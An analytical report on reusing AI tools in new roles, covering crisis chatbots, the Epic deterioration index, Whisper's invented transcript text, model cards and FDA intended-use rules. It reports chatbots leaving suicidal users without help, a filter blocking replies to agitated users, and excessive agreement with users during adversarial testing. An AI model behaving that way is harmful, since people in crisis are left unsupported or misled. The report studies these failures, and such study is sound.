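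The 90% in the last column is only a modest improvement, because 81% of all these patients avoided deterioration. A low score reduced the estimated risk from 19% to 10%, so a doctor who moved ten low-scoring patients to a field hospital should expect about one to deteriorate. Singh and colleagues therefore advised against reducing a patient's care on the basis of the index alone. The weaker AUC may partly reflect which patients were left after 48 hours. The group no longer included those who had recovered or deteriorated quickly, who were probably the easiest to tell apart.

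The evidence therefore supports using a high score to get help to a patient sooner, but not treating the lack of a high score as reassurance. Most patients scored between the two thresholds, where Singh and colleagues found the index of limited value.

Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, compared the index in its old and new roles at the same hospital. It ranked patients about equally well in both, with an AUC of 0.803 across 21,740 general hospital stays in 2019 and 0.802 across 607 stays with COVID-19. However, 20.6% of the COVID-19 group deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of the general group.

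As with the hypothetical crisis detector, the higher base rate among COVID-19 patients made warnings more likely to be right but missed cases more common. At a threshold of 64.8, the index caught 45% of the COVID-19 patients who deteriorated and gave no warning for 92% of those who didn't, so 58% of its warnings were right. If those two rates were the same for general patients, only 19% of warnings would be right. The index would miss 23 deteriorating patients per 1,000 general patients, compared with 114 per 1,000 COVID-19 patients.

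Cummings and colleagues also tested two alternatives on the COVID-19 patients. The National Early Warning Score, a public formula that any hospital can use, had an AUC of 0.773, slightly below the Epic index. PICTURE, a model their own team had trained on the same hospital's pre-pandemic records, reached 0.895. Training on that hospital's patients gave it an advantage, but its result still shows that a model can work well on a new disease without being trained on it, and that the Epic index wasn't necessarily the best model to reuse.

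Independent evidence about the original role came later. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients. They found acceptable discrimination for individual scores but poor discrimination for whole hospital stays, and worse performance for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 542,983 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.79, close to Epic's own 0.80, although results varied greatly between studies. The review advises caution about the two Michigan results on COVID-19 because they came only from patients with the disease. That is a fair objection to using them as evidence about hospital patients in general, but these were the right patients to study for decisions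 about a COVID-19 ward.

### Chatbots in a crisis

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about almost anything, so people can start using them for emotional support without anyone offering them for that purpose. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Wei (2025) said that developers did not design these chatbots primarily for emotional support, but that many people use them for advice, therapy and companionship.

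The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 13% of Americans under 18 and 22% of adults have used chatbots for mental health advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of the 1,009 who took part, 19.2% had used chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026). The survey didn't separate therapy chatbots from general ones. These figures cover everything from exam nerves to despair, so they don't show how many people turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

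A chatbot made for mental health may not be ready to handle a crisis. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, reports that none of 29 commercial chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response. Across the studies, chatbots tended to agree with experts when the risk was very low or very high, but couldn't reliably distinguish the levels in between, which a helpline would also need to judge.

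In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of 960 responses to 60 clinician-written cases, each presented in 16 variations. The chatbot recognised well-known emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. Its built-in crisis messages appeared inconsistently when the person described suicidal thoughts. The messages appeared less often when the person mentioned a specific method, although this is usually a reason for greater concern. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page on a wellness app's website, reports that the messages appeared in 4 of 14 such cases. With so few cases, the inconsistency is more informative than the exact rate.

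In the broadest recent test, *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI gave 25 language models 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, revised or added to a list of criteria for a good reply. A panel of three language models, at least two of them also among the 25, marked the replies. Each model's score is the share of the criteria it met, weighted by importance. The researchers had checked the panel's marking against clinicians' judgements, and a panel of three other models ranked the 25 almost identically.

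The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Replies prepared by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria. The table shows how the median and best models did on five of the seven kinds of criteria.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
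| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the person to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Many safety tests for chatbots score whether a model refuses or produces something harmful. Nearly all of these models would do well on such tests, but a good score is little evidence that they can calm a person down or find them help. Avoiding harmful output is therefore a poor surrogate outcome in this role.

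In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one step for getting the person help. The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported the same pattern, probably from the same research.

Most of the conversations behind the 35.3% figure offered some route to human help. Rein and colleagues read 200 of them and found that 94.5% did so, though often with a general suggestion where clinicians had wanted a particular service or safety step. The other 5.5% offered none. Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% suggests that a model still offered no route to help in about 2% of the crises it fully recognised. That estimate leaves out the roughly one-third of all conversations where the model missed at least one sign or failed to acknowledge it.

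A test with a stricter standard found more failures. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. An answer could be incomplete because of a missing detail or a dangerous omission, so these rates don't directly measure how many people would be harmed.

### Whether newer models do better

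DistressBench includes successive versions of some models, and the newer ones were not clearly better. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, lower than version 1.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6%, up from 69.4% for Fable 5, but only because it left fewer messages unanswered. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%.

Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the answer. The filter was poorly suited to this role, leaving 34.2% of conversations with increasingly agitated users without a final reply, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored every empty reply as a success. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using Anthropic's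 own app may not encounter it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test. The best results suggest that models can improve without a technical breakthrough, because at least one already does much better than the median on the weakest skills. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first partly because it wrote long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. It dropped to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length, though the adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space.

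Rein and colleagues also tested whether 22 models could recognise a better reply by showing each model its own reply next to one that met a criterion it had missed. In cases accounting for 85% of the lost score, the model didn't judge the reply that met the criterion to be better, but could identify that reply when given the criterion. Only 4% of the lost score came from criteria the model couldn't apply. The models therefore seem to judge replies by a different standard from the clinicians who wrote the criteria. This is a plausible result of moving a general assistant into crisis work, but the experiment doesn't establish where the models' standard came from or whether the clinicians' standard leads to better outcomes.

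The conversations were also short, with at most five messages from the user. In a separate exercise, testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations, most often excessive agreement with the user. These results don't show how often violations occur with ordinary users, but they are a reason to test long conversations before relying on results from short ones. All DistressBench conversations were simulated and in English, and the criteria assumed American crisis services.

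### Three routes into a new role

| | COMPAS at sentencing | Epic index for COVID-19 | Chatbots in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the role | Courts and legislatures | Hospitals in an emergency | Users, one conversation at a time |
| Documented pressures | Efforts to cut reoffending; concern about relying on intuition; official endorsements | Scarce beds and staff | Too few therapists; gaps in insurance; loneliness; low cost |
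| What made the system easy to reuse | The scores were already in the report to the judge | The index was already running in the record system | Many people already had a chatbot on their phone or computer |
| Who could test the new use | Court systems and researchers | Any hospital with the software | Mainly developers and outside researchers |

In each case, people could start using the system for the new purpose almost at once, while gathering evidence about that purpose would have taken time and money. Similarly, NEDA already had Tessa on its website when it decided to close the helpline.

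When an institution moves a tool to a new role, someone is answerable for the decision. Loomis could appeal, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court could set conditions on the tool's use for every judge in the state. But institutional backing can also discourage people from questioning a tool. The Conference of Chief Justices and the American Bar Association had promoted evidence-based tools. Kentucky's legislature had required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, so a judge there couldn't decline to consider the score until better evidence arrived.

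Acting without evidence is easiest to justify in an emergency, when waiting can also harm patients. A hospital short of intensive-care beds in April 2020 had to decide which patients to watch most closely, and an imperfect score could have been better than none. The Michigan study also shows how quickly a hospital can get useful evidence. It used scores that the hospital was already calculating, and Singh and colleagues submitted their paper on 19 June 2020, 30 days after the last admission date in the study. Other hospitals could have run the same check on their own patients while they used the index cautiously.

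When users make the change themselves, nobody reviews it beforehand. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the demand partly to a shortage of providers and to an insurance system that leaves many people without options. Someone in that position may otherwise get no help at all, so a chatbot with a mediocre score on DistressBench could still be an improvement. It could also do harm if the person uses it instead of calling a crisis line. None of these tests can distinguish between these outcomes, because they measure the chatbot's replies and not what people do afterwards.

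*Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that researchers from Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested chatbots including ChatGPT and Claude for four months, then recommended that teenagers not use them for mental health advice or emotional support. Such advice has limited effect, because an organisation can withdraw its own chatbot, as NEDA did, but can't make people stop turning to chatbots for support. Developers who know that people bring crises to their chatbots therefore need to treat crises as part of the usage profile, even if they never intended that use.

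Developers also hold the conversation records that could show how often these crises occur. In a report for the US Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) writes that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress consider funding long-term research. Such research could show whether users who confide in a chatbot later get help.

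## What model documentation says about intended use

Developers often state what an AI system is for in a document they publish with it. Someone who wants to move the system to a new role can start there, because a good document also shows which uses the developer has tested. The usual form is the *model card*, which a team mostly from Google proposed in 2018.

### The card as first proposed

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a document of one or two pages with nine sections. Three fields cover intended use. *Primary intended uses* are the tasks the developer had in mind, and *primary intended users* are the people the developer expects to use the model, such as hobbyists or businesses. *Out-of-scope uses* are related uses that people might be tempted to try. The idea for this field came from warning labels on food and toys.

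The rest of the card should let readers check whether tests support these uses. The developer chooses measures that suit the intended use, lists the groups of people, the equipment and the surroundings that could affect performance, and reports results for each. If the tests leave out something on that list, the developer should explain why in the card. The test data should represent typical use and include difficult cases. For a model meant for a workplace where the staff are all similar, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second test on people from outside the workplace, such as children and the elderly.

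Even the example cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" only partly match the test data to the intended use. One card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include describing pictures to blind people, and its intended audience is mainly young, but it was tested on photographs of celebrities, chosen as a "basic proof-of-concept". The tests didn't cover race or skin type, a gap disclosed in the card.

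The other example is a model that detects abusive comments. Its card recommends it for supporting human moderators and rules out fully automated moderation. But the test used artificial comments and involved no moderators, so its results are equally relevant to both roles. The restriction is sensible, but it is based on the developer's judgement rather than a comparison of the two roles.

The model card has clear places for three of the six parts of a deployment role: the users, the task and the version. The choice of measures partly covers the outcome. Human oversight appears only if the developer mentions it, and there is no field for the comparator. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card is only as reliable as its writer, and recommended outside audits as well.

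### How much developers fill in

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it was in October 2022. Of the site's 74,970 models, only 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify which sections each card contained.

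| | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Has a section on training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Has a section on limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Has a section on evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Names improper uses, if it has a section on uses | 8.1% | 44.6% |

Most developers described how they had made the model but not how well it worked or where it might fail. Model cards for popular models were better, though over half had no evaluation section. Of the popular models' cards that discussed limitations, 89.2% included a disclaimer, but only about half described limits of the data or the model. A typical disclaimer is that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool".

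Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of models, with no clear effect in the other. The study didn't measure whether people used the models more appropriately, so the cards could have attracted more users without improving how the models were used.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

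The median benchmark had only three of the 28 recommended documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This probably understates how much documentation has been published. The researchers had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so a field may be blank because their software didn't find published information. Even so, someone using this record to judge whether a result applied to a new role would usually find little beyond the score.

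### Whisper in the doctor's office

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. Its *Model Card*, which follows the format Mitchell and colleagues proposed, names AI researchers as the primary intended users but adds that developers may find Whisper useful for transcription, especially in English. OpenAI had evaluated the model mainly on transcription and translation into English, and reported strong transcription results in about ten languages. In the card, OpenAI advises against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors could seriously affect outcomes. It also discloses that the model may produce text nobody spoke, and strongly recommends testing it in a particular setting before using it there.

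Companies nevertheless built medical products on Whisper. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports that Hint Health, a clinical software company, added Whisper so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations. Burke and Schellmann's (2024) Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, found that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

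Doctors make decisions from their notes, so the warning seems relevant to medical transcripts, although a company could argue that a transcript isn't itself a decision. An invented drug or symptom could mislead a doctor. Burke and Schellmann describe a transcript in which Whisper added a non-existent medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

#### How often Whisper invents text

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often transcripts contained invented text, using 13,140 audio clips from recorded interviews, averaging ten seconds each. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed every clip twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for transcripts that differed from each other and were longer than what the person had said. They checked these by hand and found invented text in 187 clips,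 or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship or health condition.

The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. The model seems to handle silence and noise especially poorly. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which a later version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Medical visits include silences, such as when a doctor examines the patient, so the rate there could differ from the rate in interviews.

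A rate of 1.4% per clip can also mean a high rate per visit. A 15-minute visit contains 90 ten-second stretches. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of invented text, about 72% of visits would have some. This may explain why reports about Whisper seem to conflict. One researcher told Burke and Schellmann that he had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. At 1.4% per ten seconds, a recording of about 19 minutes would have an 80% chance of containing invented text.

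The usual measure of accuracy can hide this problem. *Update README.md*, ArthurZ's version of the card for Hugging Face, lists word error rates of 3.0% and 5.4% on two parts of a standard test. This measure counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The clips in the study contained about 14 words on average. If Whisper added 15 words to 1.4% of them, the word error rate would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points, the same rise as if it misheard a few more ordinary words. In a medical record, an invented sentence can be much more dangerous than those misheard words, because it reads fluently and nothing marks it as an error.

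Whisper also improved. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Some of the improvement was probably due to chance, because the output is partly random, but an average of 156 of these clips had failed in each earlier run. The overall rate after the update is much less certain. One clip in a random sample of 250 had a new invention, so the rate of new inventions could be as high as 2%. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper is still widely used and still produces sentences when the audio contains no speech. Developers have also trained other models on its transcripts, which could pass the fault on to those models.

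#### How OpenAI and Nabla replied

OpenAI told Burke and Schellmann that it was continually studying how to reduce invented text and that it used feedback in model updates. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Nabla (2024) replied that it had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of medical conversations rather than using the standard one. Its software writes a note from the transcript, divides the note into individual facts, and uses a language model to check each fact against the transcript and other information about the patient. A clinician reviews the result soon after the visit.

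This reply is partly convincing. As Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024) points out, a retrained model with further checks needn't have all of Whisper's faults. But the automatic check compares the note with the transcript, not the recording, so it could confirm an invented sentence in the transcript. The remaining safeguard is the clinician's memory, because Nabla doesn't keep the audio unless the clinician chooses to and the patient consents. Nabla chose this default for privacy, which is a reasonable concern, but it makes errors harder to find. It also weakens Nabla's statement that nobody had reported invented text as a significant problem, since clinicians can report only what they notice.

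Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported that its model had invented nothing on the study's 187 clips. This is good evidence that the company had fixed those failures, but weaker evidence about how often the model invents text overall, because the researchers had selected the clips for Whisper's failures and another model may fail on other clips. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies also had no comparable failures on these clips. The clips were interviews in which people retold fairy tales or described pictures, so a test on recorded medical visits would be more relevant.

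*Beyond Time Saved* cites an analysis of AI note-taking tools in medical practice in which 14 studies, generally of low quality, found a moderate reduction in doctors' documentation workload. This finding doesn't show that the notes are accurate, because a tool can save time and still put false statements in the record.

### Limiting liability and reporting evidence

The warning about Whisper also changed as other companies distributed the model. The table lists statements from the model card, Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large* and a listing by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

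| Statement | Source | What it tells someone planning a new role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI evaluated Whisper mainly on transcription and translation into English | Model card | Where to look for test results |
| Nobody has robustly evaluated its ability to tell speakers apart | Model card | What still needs testing |
| OpenAI recommends against high-risk uses | Model card | The developer thinks errors there could do serious harm |
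| Customers should use it with caution in high-risk domains | Microsoft | Much the same, but less firmly |
| It is "ready for commercial use" | NVIDIA | The distributor considers it suitable for sale or use in products |
| Whoever downloads a model assumes the risk of harm | NVIDIA | Who would bear the cost of an error |

The first two statements report where evidence exists, and the last limits liability. A reader can tell them apart by asking whether a test could show that the statement is wrong. A test could contradict the claim that Whisper transcribes about ten languages well, but not the sentence about assuming risk, because that sentence doesn't specify how often the model invents text.

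The statement that Whisper has not been robustly evaluated on telling speakers apart is more useful to a hospital than any of the warnings. A medical note has to distinguish what the doctor said from what the patient said, so the hospital knows it must test this ability or find a supplier who has.

Some proposals for better documentation mix the two kinds of statement. *Building Trust* (2024) observes that "intended use" covers who should use a model and for what, but not how. It recommends adding how the model should be used, with precise statements of how well it works. It also proposes a "scope" field for known problems the developer can't or won't fix. An example is a notice that a model has no protection against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. The notice is useful, but it doesn't include how often such attacks succeed.

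Usage policies mostly set conditions on use. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as education, housing and employment without human review. The law firm Baker Donelson quotes another clause that prohibited giving "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The firm interprets the policy revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability, and notes that people could still ask the model for such advice.

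These rules address part of a deployment role because they specify a task and some human oversight, but they don't establish that the oversight works. A clinician who reviews every AI-written note may satisfy the rule about licensed professionals even if the review catches only one invented sentence in ten. The clause on licensed advice is also hard to apply to a crisis. A chatbot that comforts a suicidal person may give no advice that requires a license, yet a poor reply could do great harm.

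A system may also perform badly at a use its policy permits. In an outside test, OpenAI's own ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies. A hospital needs results like this to decide whether to rely on a system, whatever the policy allows. Whether a developer's stated restrictions are legally binding is a separate question.

### Putting the limits beside the result

Reuel and colleagues propose attaching the information to each test result instead of making a general statement about the model. They have built Evaluation Cards for the results they collected, and the cards have two views. The research view shows the settings and the differences between tests. The summary view, for regulators and other non-specialists, has three short notes on each benchmark, headed "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". It also explains in plain language who reported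 a score and what information is missing.

Each score on the cards links to the exact test behind it. For example, the headline score of 99.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The cards also flag scores that differ between organisations, but this comparison is often impossible because 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party.

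For Whisper, the notes could look like this. The entries are invented, but they follow from the evidence above:

- **What it measures:** The share of words that the model gets wrong in recordings of people reading aloud in English.
- **Main caveat:** The average doesn't show how often the model invents whole sentences, and the recordings contain few long pauses.
- **Intended for:** Comparing transcription systems.

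A hospital manager who read these notes alongside an error rate of 3.0% would have good reason to ask for a test on medical conversations. The warning against high-risk uses doesn't indicate what to test.

The approach depends on what others publish. Another tool uses a language model to extract much of the benchmark information from existing documents, and two thirds of the benchmarks had no matching description. Filling in the cards is voluntary, and there is no pass mark. The notes also describe a benchmark's purpose, which is narrower than a deployment role. They would not normally include what a hospital would use instead of Whisper or who would check its transcripts. Interviewees liked the cards, and one said the cards saved a lot of time. But nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions about reusing evidence.

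### Models without a single purpose

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. OpenAI's product page calls even *Whisper*, a transcription model, "general-purpose", and a chatbot can draft a contract, plan a meal and discuss a bereavement. No list of intended uses could be complete, and a short one would rule out much of what people reasonably do. OpenAI acknowledges in Whisper's model card that a developer can't restrict a released model to its intended uses.

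This is a strong objection to treating a list of intended uses as a boundary, but it doesn't apply to the evidence. Every test used a particular version of the model, particular material and a particular scoring method, and these facts stay the same however many purposes the model has. The study of Whisper covered recorded interviews in English, and that would still be true if OpenAI had intended the model for hospitals from the beginning.

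Good results on many different tasks give some reason to expect a model to handle a new one, but how much depends on how similar the tasks are. Even similar tasks can give very different results, as two reading tests did for GPT-4o. A developer can't test every role customers might invent, so the organisations that choose the roles must do some of the testing. They can do it much more efficiently if the developer reports which users, tasks and conditions its own tests covered.

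## Laws that tie evidence to a stated use

A model card can advise against a use, but for some products the law requires evidence for whatever use the maker states. US law requires this for medical devices, including software, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Under both laws, officials must decide when a new use differs enough to need new evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made such decisions for decades and has published its reasons for some of them.

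### Intended use and substantial equivalence

In the United States, a product counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. That purpose is its *intended use*. The FDA briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the law excludes from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

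The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the 510(k) process, through which many medical devices reach the market. The maker names a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale, and the FDA decides whether the new device is *substantially equivalent* to it. Roughly, the two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. If the FDA finds them equivalent, the maker can sell the new device under the same rules as the predicate. If not, the new device goes into the strictest class, and the maker usually has to establish safety and effectiveness directly, through premarket approval, or ask the FDA to reclassify the device.

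Substantial equivalence is a legal rule for reusing evidence, since the maker relies partly on what the FDA already accepts about the predicate. But the predicate is another device, not the care a patient would otherwise get, so clearance doesn't by itself establish that a device does better than a trained human.

### When a narrower claim needs new evidence

In 1997 a Senate committee complained that the FDA had no consistent pattern for deciding when a device cleared for a general use could also carry a more specific claim. Congress told the agency to explain how it made these decisions, and the FDA responded with *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998).

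A narrower claim might seem to need no new evidence. Breast tissue is soft tissue, so a scanner cleared for looking at soft tissue is already cleared for looking at breasts. However, a specific claim often promises more than the general one did. The guidance ranks claims by how specific they are:

| Level | Diagnostic devices | Devices for treatment or prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure something, such as heart rate | Perform a function, such as cutting |
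| 2 | Measure it in a particular group of people or part of the body | Perform it on a type of tissue |
| 3 | Use the measurement for a clinical purpose, such as screening | Perform it on a particular organ or organ system |
| 4 | Affect an outcome, such as deaths from breast cancer | Treat a particular disease or group of people |
| 5 | | Affect an outcome, such as how often cancer goes into lasting remission |

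Two FDA decisions on ultrasound scanners, both with the general use of evaluating soft tissue, show how much the level matters. The FDA accepted a claim that one scanner could pick out small parts such as tendons and nerves, because this only specified the anatomical detail that better technology could reveal. It refused a claim that a scanner could help tell harmless breast lumps from cancerous ones. Mistaking a cancerous lump for a harmless one could delay a biopsy, while missing a tendon rarely matters much.

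Reviewers consider seven criteria along with these levels:

1. *Risk.* Does the specific use bring risks that the general use normally doesn't?
2. *Public health impact.* Does it affect public health much more, for example because far more people would use the device?
3. *Knowledge base.* Is there evidence that doctors already regard it as part of the general use?
4. *Endpoints.* How far do the measures used to evaluate the general use apply to the specific one?
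5. *Tool or treatment.* Does a doctor use the device to perform a task, as with a scalpel, or is the device itself the treatment?
6. *Adjunctive therapy.* Does the specific use need another product that the general use doesn't?
7. *Design changes.* Do changes made for the specific use make the device less suitable for the rest of the general use?

The FDA doesn't add these up into a score, and it declined to draw a bright line.

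One refusal concerned a blood test that measured Factor VII, a clotting protein, in patients who had or might have a rare deficiency. Its maker wanted to claim that the test could also predict strokes in adults without symptoms. The test would have measured Factor VII just as accurately in these adults, but that didn't show that the result predicted strokes, and little published research supported the claim. A high reading could also have led healthy people to have invasive tests or treatment.

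Another refusal concerned suction devices, which surgeons used to clear tissue and fluid during operations. Makers wanted to sell new versions for removing body fat, which would make suction the purpose of the operation rather than an aid to the surgeon. No controlled trial had tested the devices for fat removal. Removing large amounts of fat also raised new questions, such as whether it would disturb the patient's metabolism or leave the skin permanently sagging.

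The FDA accepted a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, when its maker added a specific claim for children with ulcers. The agency had no evidence that the risks would differ substantially, and doctors already knew a lot about how the test worked at different ages. The second reason is much better than the first, because a lack of evidence of a difference may only mean that nobody looked for one. Existing knowledge about other age groups took the place of a new study in children.

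The FDA also let condom makers move from a general claim about preventing sexually transmitted disease to a specific claim about HIV. The general claim predated the discovery of HIV, and the FDA was concerned about how much evidence of effectiveness was available. But condoms block HIV the same way they block other infections, their safety was well established, and the potential benefit was enormous.

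Public health impact counted against the Factor VII test and in favour of condoms. These outcomes can be consistent, because a large impact makes a mistake in either direction more harmful, and the FDA had strong reasons to expect condoms to work against HIV but weak reasons to expect the blood test to predict strokes. The FDA therefore can't decide a case on public health impact without considering the other criteria.

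The FDA was less strict than these cases suggest. Six of the eleven decisions described in the guidance are refusals, but the agency chose its examples to illustrate a range and notes that it cleared the vast majority of such claims, some only after seeing clinical data.

### A prevention chatbot under the FDA's criteria

Suppose the FDA had cleared a chatbot to support adults at risk of an eating disorder, based on a trial of a prevention course. Its maker now wants to add a claim that it supports people in crisis. The entries below are a judgement about this hypothetical case, not an FDA decision.

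| Criterion | Crisis support compared with the course | Does it suggest a new intended use? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A bad reply could contribute to a death within hours | Yes |
| Public health impact | Some people might use the chatbot instead of calling a crisis line | Yes |
| Knowledge base | Most tests of chatbots in a crisis measure replies, not what happens to people | Yes |
| Endpoints | Concern about weight after six months doesn't measure whether someone is safe tonight | Yes |
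| Tool or treatment | The chatbot itself delivers the help in both roles | No |
| Adjunctive therapy | Trained people must be available to take over | Probably, although the criterion mentions products and this is a service |
| Design changes | Handing over to a human quickly suits a crisis but would interrupt the course | Depends on the redesign |

The FDA would very likely find the chatbot not equivalent. Reviewers might not even need the criteria, because crisis support isn't a narrower form of prevention. If the maker had first obtained clearance for something as broad as "emotional support", crisis support would have looked like a special case of it rather than a new use, and the argument would have been closer.

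None of the seven criteria directly covers the comparator, which was the most important gap when NEDA replaced its helpline with Tessa. The FDA has nevertheless considered it in particular cases. The agency refused a claim that a device for destroying tissue could treat prostate cancer, partly because this would significantly change the standard of care. It also refused a freezing device for destroying the lining of the womb. Surgeons normally looked directly at the tissue while treating such patients, but the new device would have made them rely on ultrasound, changing human oversight as well as the comparator.

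### Mental-health chatbots and the wording of a claim

A few words in an advertisement can determine whether the maker of a mental-health chatbot has to produce any evidence, even if the software stays the same. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. According to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026), a product claimed to help people manage stress falls within that guidance, but one claimed to help treat an anxiety disorder remains regulated.

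The FDA also revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but the exemption it describes is of little use for a public chatbot. The exemption covers software that makes recommendations to health professionals, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains, and people who consult a chatbot in a crisis are usually not acting as professionals. Even software for professionals remains a regulated device if they use it for time-critical decisions, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG.

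The FDA has not authorised any generative AI product for a mental-health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by a wellness-app company, found none among the 1,614 AI authorisations on the agency's list as of 29 September 2026. The list does include six AI aids for diagnosing autism (Moen, 2026, *can a chatbot diagnose you?*), so the FDA's 2025 briefing paper was too broad in stating that none of the agency's AI devices was for mental health.

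The FDA has cleared some mental-health software that isn't conversational AI. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista for treating the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, alongside clinician-managed outpatient care. The cleared use specifies the patients, the symptoms and the human oversight, so a clinic can easily tell when it is about to go beyond the evidence.

#### Widening one device's use step by step

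In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical device that moves from role to role. It began as a prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA then proposed several extensions. The table combines two FDA records of the meeting, the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) and the approved minutes, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

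| Proposed extension | What the committee thought it would need |
|---|---|
| Sell it without a prescription to people with a diagnosis of depression | Restriction to mild cases, evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable check of the diagnosis, and long-term safety data |
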